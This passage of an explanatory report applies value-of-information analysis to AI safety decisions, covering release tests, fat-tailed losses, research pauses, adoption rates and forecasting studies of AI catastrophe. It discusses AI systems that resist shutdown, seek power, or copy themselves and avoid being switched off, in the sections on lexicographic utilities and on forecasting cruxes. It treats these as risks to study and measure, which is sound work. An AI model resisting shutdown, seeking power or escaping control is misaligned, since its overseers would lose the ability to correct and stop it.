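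Giving up on probabilities altogether makes things worse. A developer that looks only at its worst possible cost will add safeguards, at a cost of 40. With perfect information its worst cost is still 40, because the model might turn out to be dangerous, so by this standard perfect information is worthless. Savage objected to the rule in 1954 because it could lead someone to ignore even "extensive" information, and he suggested minimising the worst regret instead. His rule gives a more sensible answer here, because perfect information reduces the developer's worst regret from 40 to zero. Parmigiani later argued that Savage's rule had the same flaw, but Sadler (2015) found it more resilient to this criticism.

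### Losses with no upper limit

So far L has been large but finite. Suppose instead that the model has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, a 0.5% chance of causing a loss of 10,000, a 0.05% chance of causing a loss of 100,000, and so on. Each step adds 50 to the expected loss from release. If the steps never end, the expected loss is infinite.

Such a distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly than on a bell curve as the outcomes get worse. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), the economist Martin Weitzman gave a reason to expect fat tails whenever we don't understand the system that produces the damage, and applied it to global warming. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, an analyst who has to estimate its spread from limited data can't rule out that the spread is much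 larger than it looks, and allowing for that possibility fattens the tail. Weitzman found that the tail stays fat even after Bayesian learning, so more data doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

According to Weitzman's dismal theorem, as Nordhaus (2010) summarises it, society's expected loss from rare, extreme events is indefinitely large under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion. Cost-benefit analysis can't be applied under those conditions.

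Nordhaus also wrote the main reply, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009). He accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that exclude a wide range of uncertain scenarios. The distribution's tail has to be fat enough, and people's aversion to ruin has to grow fast enough as losses mount, for the theorem to apply. If there is a worst possible outcome with a finite value, the expected loss is finite too. Weitzman (2011) answered that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its technical details.

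VOI again depends largely on whether a full precaution exists. If safeguards prevent every loss in the series, the regret bound still applies. The total probability of danger is about 5.6%, so the EVPI is 40 × 0.944, or about 37.8, even though the expected cost of release is infinite. The dismal theorem concerns the size of a loss and does not account for the cost of preventing it.

If a test misses the same share of dangerous models at every level of severity, even if that share is only one in a million, the expected loss from release is still infinite after a clear result. The developer will therefore keep the safeguards whatever the test shows, so its EVSI is zero. If no option removes the tail, every action has an infinite expected loss, and VOI is undefined because calculating it would mean subtracting infinity from infinity.

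Setting a worst possible loss makes the answer finite again, but the answer then depends on the limit the analyst chooses, and the analyst could not determine the right limit by testing. If the series stops at a loss of a million, the expected loss from release is 200 and the evaluation from the release example is worth about 10.4. If it stops at a billion, the expected loss is 350 and the evaluation is worth nothing.

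Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities people should consider when making political decisions. The same seems true of disagreements about AI risk. Two people can read the same evaluation results and disagree about whether the evaluation was worth running, because one includes human extinction in the analysis and the other leaves it out as too speculative.

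### Preferences without a common scale

All the calculations so far assume that every outcome has a place on one scale. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that safe AI systems need to drop two parts of that assumption. Their paper is about designing an AI assistant, but their arguments can also apply to a release decision.

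Completeness means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Benavoli and colleagues think that people often have several competing utilities and no fixed way to trade them off. Developers train language models on human judgements of which of two answers is better, and the judges usually can't call the answers incomparable. When forced to choose, they may pick different answers on different days, which makes a perfectly rational person look erratic to the assistant. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the assistant is also certain about what the person wants, it will never defer to them. They recover the result that deferring to a rational person is never a dominated choice by letting people state that two options are incomparable.

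A developer with incomplete preferences would calculate a separate VOI for each of its utilities, but these can still agree on whether to buy the information. Suppose the prior is the original 5% and the developer can't decide whether a catastrophe should count as 1,000 or 4,000. Perfect information is worth 38 either way. The evaluation is worth 25.6 on the lower figure and 10.6 on the higher one, so if it costs 10, the developer should buy it without having to choose between them. If the developer also thinks that 100,000 might be right, the evaluation is worth nothing on that figure, and the calculation no longer settles whether to buy it.

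The other part is the Archimedean property, which implies that enough of a lesser good can always outweigh a greater one. Benavoli and colleagues drop it to deal with shutdown. An AI system should obey an order to shut down however much it could achieve by carrying on. A finite bonus for obeying can't guarantee this, because the combined value of the system's tasks will exceed the bonus if there are enough of them. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because it outweighs every other difference between actions and leaves the system unable to tell a good action from a bad one. They instead use a lexicographic utility, under which the system compares options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties.

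A developer could treat catastrophe the same way, minimising its probability first and counting money only to break ties. The threshold probability is then zero, so the developer adds safeguards if there is any chance of danger. With fully effective safeguards, perfect information is still worth 38, because it saves money without adding risk. Any test that could miss a dangerous model is worthless, because some chance of danger remains even when a very reliable test finds none. These results are much the same as for an infinite loss.

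Without fully effective safeguards, strict priority implies that a test that lowered the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion would be worth any amount of money, which is absurd. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the example of a robot that gives strict priority to "do not kill" and might refuse to drive out for coffee, since any drive could end in a fatal accident. They consider shutdown more tractable because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. A decision to release a model has neither advantage, so strict priority is a poor basis for valuing tests of it. A developer could instead apply the priority only above a stated level of risk, as published risk thresholds do. A test would then have value if its result could move the model's estimated risk across that level.

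### Belief and Plausibility

The trouble may start with asking experts for a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) proposes asking for more than that. His example is a die with three hidden faces and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. Judging by the visible faces alone, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six faces is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four faces could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The difference between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance.

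Lohn would describe an expert's opinion about AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C, which in this section has so far meant the cost of safeguards), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, and probability = C/(C + N).

Ignorance drops out of the last formula, so very different opinions can have the same probability. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 0.25. An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. An expert with the second knows almost nothing, so Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997. Lohn also shows that a sceptical group that puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group that puts it at 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe. They would then disagree only about the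 evidence against it and how much they don't know.

Lohn's framework doesn't yield a measure of VOI as it stands, because it doesn't specify any actions, costs or rule for choosing, and without those there is no decision for information to improve. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) offers something closer to a rule, which is to act only if confidence that the action is warranted exceeds a threshold set in advance. The paper allows this confidence to be expressed in a framework like Lohn's, but it doesn't prescribe the threshold or attach a value to being right. Its rule could therefore identify a test that might change the decision without showing what the change was worth.

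One could add the missing parts from the release example, most simply by treating Belief and Plausibility as the lowest and highest probabilities of danger, although Lohn warns that this isn't always appropriate when sources conflict. With L at 1,000 and safeguards at 40, the EVPI is 30 for the expert who claims to know everything. For the expert who knows almost nothing, it could be anywhere from 0.12 to 38.4, a range too wide to help much in setting a budget.

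Both experts start at 25%, but they would react differently to a test. Suppose the model passes a test that both consider half reliable, written as [0, 0.5, 0.5]. Lohn describes a standard method for combining such triplets, Dempster's rule, which multiplies them together, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. The expert who claimed to know everything drops to about 14%, still far above the 4% threshold, and keeps the safeguards. The other drops to about 0.1% and releases the model. Only the second expert had a reason to run the test, because it changed only that expert's decision.

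So the ignorance figure gives a VOI analyst necessary information that a single probability leaves out. To calculate an EVSI from it, however, the analyst also needs the probability of a clear test result, which an expert who is 99.6% ignorant can hardly estimate. A Bayesian would express the ignorance as a distribution over possible probabilities, from which the analyst could calculate the chance of a clear result. Lohn objects that such distributions impose a structure that the evidence rarely justifies.

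The result also depends on how the experts' opinions are combined. Lohn takes two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.32. If they assign it to there being no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 0.042, and Yager's rule, which counts conflict between experts as ignorance, gives 0.03. In the second case, an organisation with a 4% threshold for Belief would add safeguards if it used Dempster's rule but release the model if it used Yager's. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results, and that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable".

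His more modest practical recommendation is that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe happening. Someone choosing between evaluations could use the answers without calculating anything, since an expert who reports little evidence either way is more likely to change their mind after a test than one who gives the same probability and claims to have seen all the evidence.

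## Theory: learning while the technology keeps changing

In the release example, the developer tested a model and then made a decision about that same model, so it didn't matter how long the test took. Real tests take time, and while they run, developers build new models. The VOI of a test then also depends on how much relevance its finding loses and on the losses from waiting for the result.

### A half-life for findings

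Suppose a finding is worth v a month while it is fully relevant. (If the developer faces a decision like the release example every three months, and the evaluation is worth 25.6 each time, v is about 8.5.) Suppose also that the finding loses half its relevance every H months. The clock starts when the study starts, because that is when researchers have to choose a model to work on. A study that takes D months is then worth

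value = v × (H / ln 2) × 2^(−D/H).

The last factor is the relevance left when the study ends, which is 25% for a 12-month study with a six-month half-life. The middle factor adds up the finding's usefulness over all later months, which comes to about 8.7 months' worth for the same half-life.

| | Half-life of 6 months | Half-life of 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week test | 8.2v | 86v |
| 12-month study | 2.2v | 75v |

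Faster technological change lowers the value of slow studies more than that of quick tests. Shortening the half-life from five years to six months divides the value of the quick test by about 10 and the value of the slow study by about 35. With the five-year half-life, the slow study is worth almost as much as the quick test, and researchers would choose it if it were just 15% more informative per month. With the six-month half-life, it would have to be nearly four times as informative.

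The two-week test still loses nine-tenths of its value, but this figure may overstate the loss, because developers who replace their models more often also make release decisions more often, which raises v. If there were ten times as many decisions a month, the two-week test would be worth about as much as before, while the 12-month study would still have lost most of its value.

The second term is the cost of waiting, which applies only if the developer holds back a release while the study runs. With the six-month half-life, the two-week test is worth waiting for if a month's delay costs less than about 16v, and the 12-month study only if it costs less than 0.18v.

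Researchers can also choose a study's length. Suppose v grows with the square root of that length, as the precision of an average grows with the square root of the sample size. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, the best length for a half-life of H is then H/(2 ln 2), which is about four months for a six-month half-life and three and a half years for a five-year one. This is somewhat reassuring for AI evaluators, because short studies are best when the field moves fast.

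Health economists already use both terms. *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients*, a British study of surgery, assumes that patients will benefit from its findings for five years and discounts future value at 3.5% a year, which halves it in about 20 years. Carlson and colleagues subtracted the time each cancer trial would need to recruit and follow its patients. With their ten-year horizon, a year's delay removes about a tenth of the value. The calculation for AI differs only in the half-life.

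### How quickly findings about AI go out of date

Nobody has measured the half-life of AI safety findings. The nearest evidence is about benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and how often a new model takes the lead.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI launched in July 2025. The best model then solved about 5% of them (AI World gave 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98% and describes as saturating the test. The first and last scores are for slightly different tests, because Epoch AI revised the set in June 2026 and cut it from 48 problems to 43 (systems-analysis.ru). A change of five problems can't account for a rise of more than 90 points.

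Findings based on the benchmark also went out of date. In the GPT-5 period, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that the models then available would solve under 70% of FrontierMath no matter how many times they were run. That may well have been correct for those models, but it was little guide to what their successors could solve.

FrontierMath is an extreme case. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks between one month and nine and a half years old. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and are near the highest seen. To measure this, they divide the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the statistical error in that gap. Nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were saturated more often.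 Benchmarks written by experts were less prone to saturation, while keeping the test questions secret made little difference.

The other half were still useful, some of them after years. But the sample leans towards widely used benchmarks, because most had to appear in at least five developers' reports, and developers drop tests that no longer make their models look good or set them apart. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older standards, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which adds that developers may also omit a test because of cost or image. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) followed 39 models across 14 benchmarks and found that the benchmarks saturated at different times, so the set of informative tests kept changing. An analyst comparing this year's model with one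 from three years ago may have few tests that are informative about both.

A saturated benchmark no longer works for comparing leading models. A finding about one model goes out of date when people stop using that model or a more capable one overtakes it. Four models set a record on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities between 12 September 2024 and 16 April 2025, about one every two and a half months.

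The half-life then depends on how much of a finding's relevance survives each change of leader. If a finding loses a quarter of its relevance with each change, its half-life is about six months. For the half-life to be five years, it must lose less than 3% with each change. The half-life therefore depends on the finding as well as the industry, so an analyst can't work it out only from how fast models are changing.

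A report that one model refuses a particular set of dangerous requests probably has a half-life near the short end of the range. A finding about a training method that every developer uses, or about how much a group of novices in a laboratory gains from expert-level advice, could last much longer. Even a small lasting part makes a large difference to a study's value. Suppose most of the 12-month study's findings have a six-month half-life, but some have a five-year half-life. The study becomes more valuable than the two-week test once the lasting part is about 8% of its findings. If the lasting part is 20%, the study is worth about 17v, twice as much as the test. Before rejecting a slow study because the field moves quickly, an analyst should therefore ask what they could learn from it about the next model.

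### Slowing down in order to learn

The half-life example treats the pace of technological change as given, but governments and developers could slow it to leave time for research. The economist Li Gan (2026) models that choice in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asking whether a regulator can promise to keep the risk of catastrophe low without delaying development too long.

The model starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Capability rises from 0 to 1 between these points, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer divides its computing power between customers (45%), capability research (50%) and safety research (5%). Computing power doubles every six months, and better AIs speed up the research that produces the next ones, so most of the progress comes late.

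Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. The knowledge reduces the hazard, which is the chance per month of an irreversible loss of control over AI, given that none has happened yet:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it accumulates for as long as the model runs. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability rises, regardless of how long that takes. A pause therefore stops step hazard but not state hazard. Both hazards halve each time S rises by 0.69 (ln 2).

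The regulator promises a risk ceiling, which limits the combined hazard from three companies to 0.0492 a month. It also promises a deadline, under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival country could overtake in about a year.

Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. To get below the ceiling, the developer has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. If it devoted all its computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of roughly 17 months. It has 30 months, made up of 18 months of full-speed development and 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months would be too short, and no policy could meet both the hazard ceiling and the limit on delay.

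Keeping them also requires time for development. Under Gan's proposed policy, the developer puts everything into safety research for a year, without advancing its models, and then follows its original development path exactly one year late. Because its computing power quadruples during that year, development that would have needed 50% of it then needs only 12.5%, and the developer spends the rest on safety. This works if productivity is at least 0.69 times Gan's central figure. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times that figure, nobody knows whether some other policy would succeed.

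#### What a month of learning is worth

Gan also derives a value for a short pause, which is close in form to the two terms above:

value of a month = mA − w.

Here m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard from running the current model during a month's pause. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so the first month of pause removes about 0.117 of cumulative hazard, which lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points. The value of a pause falls as development proceeds, because less hazard lies ahead and the current model is more dangerous to keep running, and it turns negative just before month 16. If the developer moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety during the pause, the first month is worth more than twice as much.

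A pause is useful only because somebody learns something during it. If safety research achieved nothing, one of the proposals Gan examines, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, since the developer would spend longer at each dangerous level. (An early pause would still help a little even then. Computing power builds up while the developer waits, and it afterwards passes through the dangerous levels faster.)

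These results assume that knowledge gained on early models fully protects later ones. Gan relaxes this assumption by letting knowledge fade as capability rises. If half of it is lost over the whole period, the best date for a year-long pause moves from the start to month 2, with hardly any gain from the change. If safety research also becomes three times as productive on the strongest models, the best date is month 9. A pause then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 points, compared with 45 for an immediate one, so learning early does nearly as well as learning at the best moment, even with substantial fading.

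In this version, findings go out of date only as the technology advances, so a pause also keeps them current. In the half-life example, a 12-month study that finished while the technology stood still would be worth 8.7v, four times its value if the technology kept changing. This effect alone would justify the pause if pausing sacrificed less than about 0.54v a month. The pause would have to cover everyone whose models the finding describes, which one developer can't arrange alone.

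#### Whether the cost difference is a value of information

With productivity at 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed with the central productivity. Full speed would be more dangerous at 0.69, so this comparison slightly understates how much the policy reduces the risk. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years.

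Better evidence reduces the services lost to the promises. A regulator that could rule out any productivity below the central figure would need only 7.5 months of initial learning and could leave 39% of computing power for customers afterwards. That policy would reduce five-year services by 4.1%, about nine percentage points less than without the evidence. This difference looks like the value of learning how productive safety research is.

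It is only one input to that value, because Gan gives no probabilities for the levels of productivity a study might find. If the regulator thought there was an even chance of good news, the expected saving would be half as large. Bad news could also be valuable, because a regulator that learned productivity was below 0.57 would know not to make a promise that nobody could keep.

The two policies also leave different risks. At the central productivity, the policy that gives up more services leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, and the other leaves 8%. Switching from the first to the second would save nine points of services and add six points of risk, and Gan deliberately doesn't convert one into the other. If the regulator would give up more than about 1.5 points of services to avoid each extra point of risk, it would keep the first policy even after good news from the study, so the study would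 have no value for choosing between these two policies.

The inputs are forecasters' judgments and illustrative values, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75%, the year's lead over a rival and the number of companies all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The productivity of safety research comes from it indirectly. The group judged that strict oversight would reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40%, and Gan treated that oversight as a 12-month pause and chose the productivity that produced the 40%. The even split between state and step hazard, the shares of computing power and the rate at which AI speeds up research are illustrative. Gan presents the numbers as implications of these judgments. Other forecasters put the full-speed risk far lower, but using their estimates wouldn't change the required productivity, because Gan sets the ceiling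 in proportion to the risk. If a regulator fixed the ceiling instead, the required productivity would depend on the risk estimate.

Even so, someone who wants to know whether slowing down is worthwhile should first find out how much safety research reduces risk and how well its results carry over to stronger models. Nobody has yet measured that reduction in units of hazard.

### Learning by waiting and learning through use

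Gan's developer learns by doing research. Economists have also asked how quickly a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful while it is still learning about the harm. Their recommendations differ mainly because they assume different things about where the learning comes from and whether people can reverse adoption.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns by waiting. A new technology grows faster than the old one, but it may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and this holds equally whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does.

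An industry should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the chance of a disaster now, times the chance of being stuck with the technology, times the loss from being stuck. The only reason to wait is that an industry may be unable to switch back. If every industry always could, the chance of being stuck would be zero, and each should adopt as soon as the new technology was more productive.

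In the numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, half of the industries that adopt the technology would be stuck with it, and full adoption should take about 40 years. If the technology grows at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth makes any eventual disaster bigger, and makes the loss from a short delay smaller relative to the enormous benefits still to come. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth means adoption should be faster.

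This differs from the half-life example, where speed made slow learning less valuable, because findings never go out of date in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Whether the technology is disastrous is fixed, so a year of using early models without a disaster is just as informative about much later ones. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that learning is slow, with the odds of a disaster taking about 14 years to halve. If each generation of AI brings its own dangers, a year without a disaster is weaker evidence about later models, and waiting another year is less valuable.

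Joshua Gans (a different economist from Li Gan) changes the source of learning in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), where society discovers harm by using the technology. The more widely people adopt AI in the first of two periods, the more likely they are to notice any harm before the second. Gans compares this with "lab learning", where tests may reveal the harm without any adoption.

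An example calculated with his model shows how much depends on these assumptions. In the example, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first, and lab tests have a 50% chance of detecting real harm. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 25%. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period for an optimist, who puts that probability just below 25%, and a pessimist, who puts it just above.

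| | Optimist (20% chance of harm) | Pessimist (28% chance of harm) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 0% |
| Learning through use, reversible | 100% | 100% |
| Learning through use, irreversible | 69% | 42% |
| Lab learning, reversible | 100% | 0% |
| Lab learning, irreversible | 0% | 0% |

If adoption is reversible and use is the only way to learn, even the pessimist should adopt AI everywhere. The expected loss in the first period is 0.12. In return, there is a 72% chance of finding out that AI is harmless and gaining a benefit worth 0.9 in the second, which is worth 0.65 on average. The loss is the price of the information. (The draft of January 2024 puts a minus sign where a plus belongs in its formula for how pessimistic one can be and still adopt. With the figures used here, the correct limit is a 39% chance of harm.)

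When adoption can't be undone, the optimist and the pessimist should act more alike. Both should adopt partially, enough to have a fair chance of noticing harm but not so much that they are stuck with all of it. If they can learn about the harm in a laboratory and adoption can't be undone, the optimist should wait as well, and learning in a laboratory never gives anyone a reason to adopt sooner.

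Gans considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can notice while they are still limited. Learning through use works fairly well for these harms, because laboratories can miss how people change their behaviour around a new technology. It works badly for a loss of control over AI, because the first clear sign could be the catastrophe. The laboratory rows apply to that kind of harm, and in those rows evaluations before release become more valuable as the decision becomes harder to undo.

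Limited release falls between the two. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it. A small trial exposes the system to real users while keeping the decision reversible, but it can't reveal a harm that appears only at scale.

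*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for that possibility by combining both kinds of learning. People learn more as they scale the technology up and as time passes, and some side effects appear only when both have happened. New evidence can also change the meaning of old results, so a finding that seemed unimportant may gain value. Scaling up is irreversible, so going slowly preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives.

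Koh and Sanguanmoo model a company that chooses how fast to scale up a technology and may care too little about harm to others. The regulator doesn't know what the company is learning in private. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may have scaled at each date, which the regulator revises as it learns. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology. This stops the company from going faster than the regulator would. If the company goes slower, it may have seen bad news or be keeping its options open, and a more cautious regulator has no reason to hurry it. The adaptive limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace.

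The regulator doesn't have to know how the company learns, which removes one difficult input. But to work out its own preferred path, it still needs a probability of harm, a measure of the harm's severity, and some idea of how much it would learn from another month of waiting or another step up in scale. These are the inputs of a VOI analysis, and the theorem doesn't supply them.

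## Forecasting studies that scored questions about AI catastrophe

A regulator that lacks these inputs can ask people to estimate them. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for AI risk in two studies, with data almost entirely from 2022 and 2023. These studies seem to be the most direct attempts yet to quantify the value of information from answering questions about AI catastrophe.

Both studies recruited some of their participants from a tournament that the institute ran between June and October 2022. The tournament included specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with an unusually good record on short-term questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither materially changed the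 other's views. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The second study, a follow-up, looked for evidence that might change people's minds where arguments had failed.

### A score for changed beliefs

Each study starts from an ultimate question, U. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked whether AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100. It then looked for cruxes, nearer-term questions whose answers would change someone's probability for U. For each crux c, a rater gives P(U), P(c), and P(U|c), the probability of U if the answer to the crux is yes. The probability of U if the answer is no follows from these, because the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to P(U).

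Suppose a rater gives P(U) = 0.2, P(c) = 0.3 and P(U|c) = 0.4. Cases where c resolves yes account for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the 0.2. The other 0.08 comes from cases where c resolves no, so P(U|not c) = 0.08/0.7, or about 0.114. A yes would double this rater's estimate of U, and a no would cut it by about 43%.

The institute measures these shifts with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a shift from p to q it is

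KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Imagine that forecasters earn the logarithm of whatever probability they gave to the outcome that occurs. The divergence is then how much more someone who has moved to q expects to earn than someone who has stayed at p, if q is right. The shift from 0.2 to 0.4 comes to 0.105 and the shift from 0.2 to 0.114 comes to 0.026. Weighting each by its probability gives

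0.3 × 0.105 + 0.7 × 0.026 = 0.050.

Learning the answer to U itself would be worth 0.500 to this rater on the same scale, which is the maximum, so the crux scores about 10% of the maximum. The institute reports this percentage because a rater who is already nearly certain about U has little left to learn, and so gets low raw scores on every question.

McCaslin and colleagues call this measure the value of information, but "belief-change score" would be clearer because the calculation includes no actions, costs or losses.

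The institute's second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much the answer to a question should be expected to reduce disagreement between two people. The institute measures disagreement by how much each person would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right. It calculates this for their current views and for the views they would hold after a yes and after a no, then takes the expected fall. If they also disagree about how likely a yes is, the institute uses the geometric mean of their odds, which gives about 5.5% for probabilities of 25% and 1%. A negative result means they should expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

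In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give an example in which Alice puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. Their disagreement is almost entirely about whether the growth will happen, so finding out would remove about 99% of it.

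### The questions that scored highest

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees gave their probability of extinction and then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change it. Writers turned the answers into 75 yes-or-no questions with precise resolution rules. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. Eleven experts rated random parts of the shortlist. The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

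The table gives some of the mean scores, as percentages of the maximum. An "aligned" AI is one that reliably does what people intend.

| Question | Due | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by accident, and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
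| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens are feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment is very difficult and politicians neglect it | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
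| OpenAI says it has solved the alignment of superintelligent AI (the best popular question) | 2027 | 0.28% | not asked |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = .025). The ratio was eleven for later questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison is biased towards the interview questions. The researchers picked most of their shortlist because those questions scored well in the first round, but the popular platform questions were ones that interested people on forecasting sites and had not been selected by score. A fairer test would apply the same filter to the 265 platform questions the researchers collected.

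The ratio also depends heavily on one superforecaster, who gave the second question in the table only a 0.5% chance of a yes but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. This rating scores 25% of the maximum. Without it, the question's mean would be about 0.5%, and the nine-fold advantage would be roughly six-fold. McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean because an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is reasonable, but no difference between individual questions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order of the table could easily change with other raters.

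For the experts, questions due in 2040 or later scored 5.9% on average, while those due by 2030 scored 0.63%, a significant difference (p = .043). This makes such questions less useful for release decisions, because the people most worried about AI expect to learn most from answers that will arrive decades after the decisions that concern them.

McCaslin and colleagues describe the amount of labour required as a primary limitation of the method. They had to conduct more than 20 interviews, write 75 questions and collect conditional forecasts, and the project ran from May 2022 to October 2023. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions afterwards. The researchers would now write only one or two questions per interview, perhaps with help from language models or paid crowds, and would keep the full process for important topics with large research budgets. A developer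 with a few weeks to decide would need the shorter process.

### What might narrow the gap between two camps

In the second study, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes that would reduce disagreement. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

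Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and held moderated video calls in which each had to summarise the other's views. By the end, both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. The sceptics' median forecast moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

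Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four more carefully worded questions.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic gave it 1%. A yes would raise the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, while a no would leave the concerned group's at about 23%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would reduce the gap between their forecasts by about 5%,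 from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

This is mildly encouraging for people who run evaluations. The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, and the concerned group would be somewhat less worried if years passed without one.

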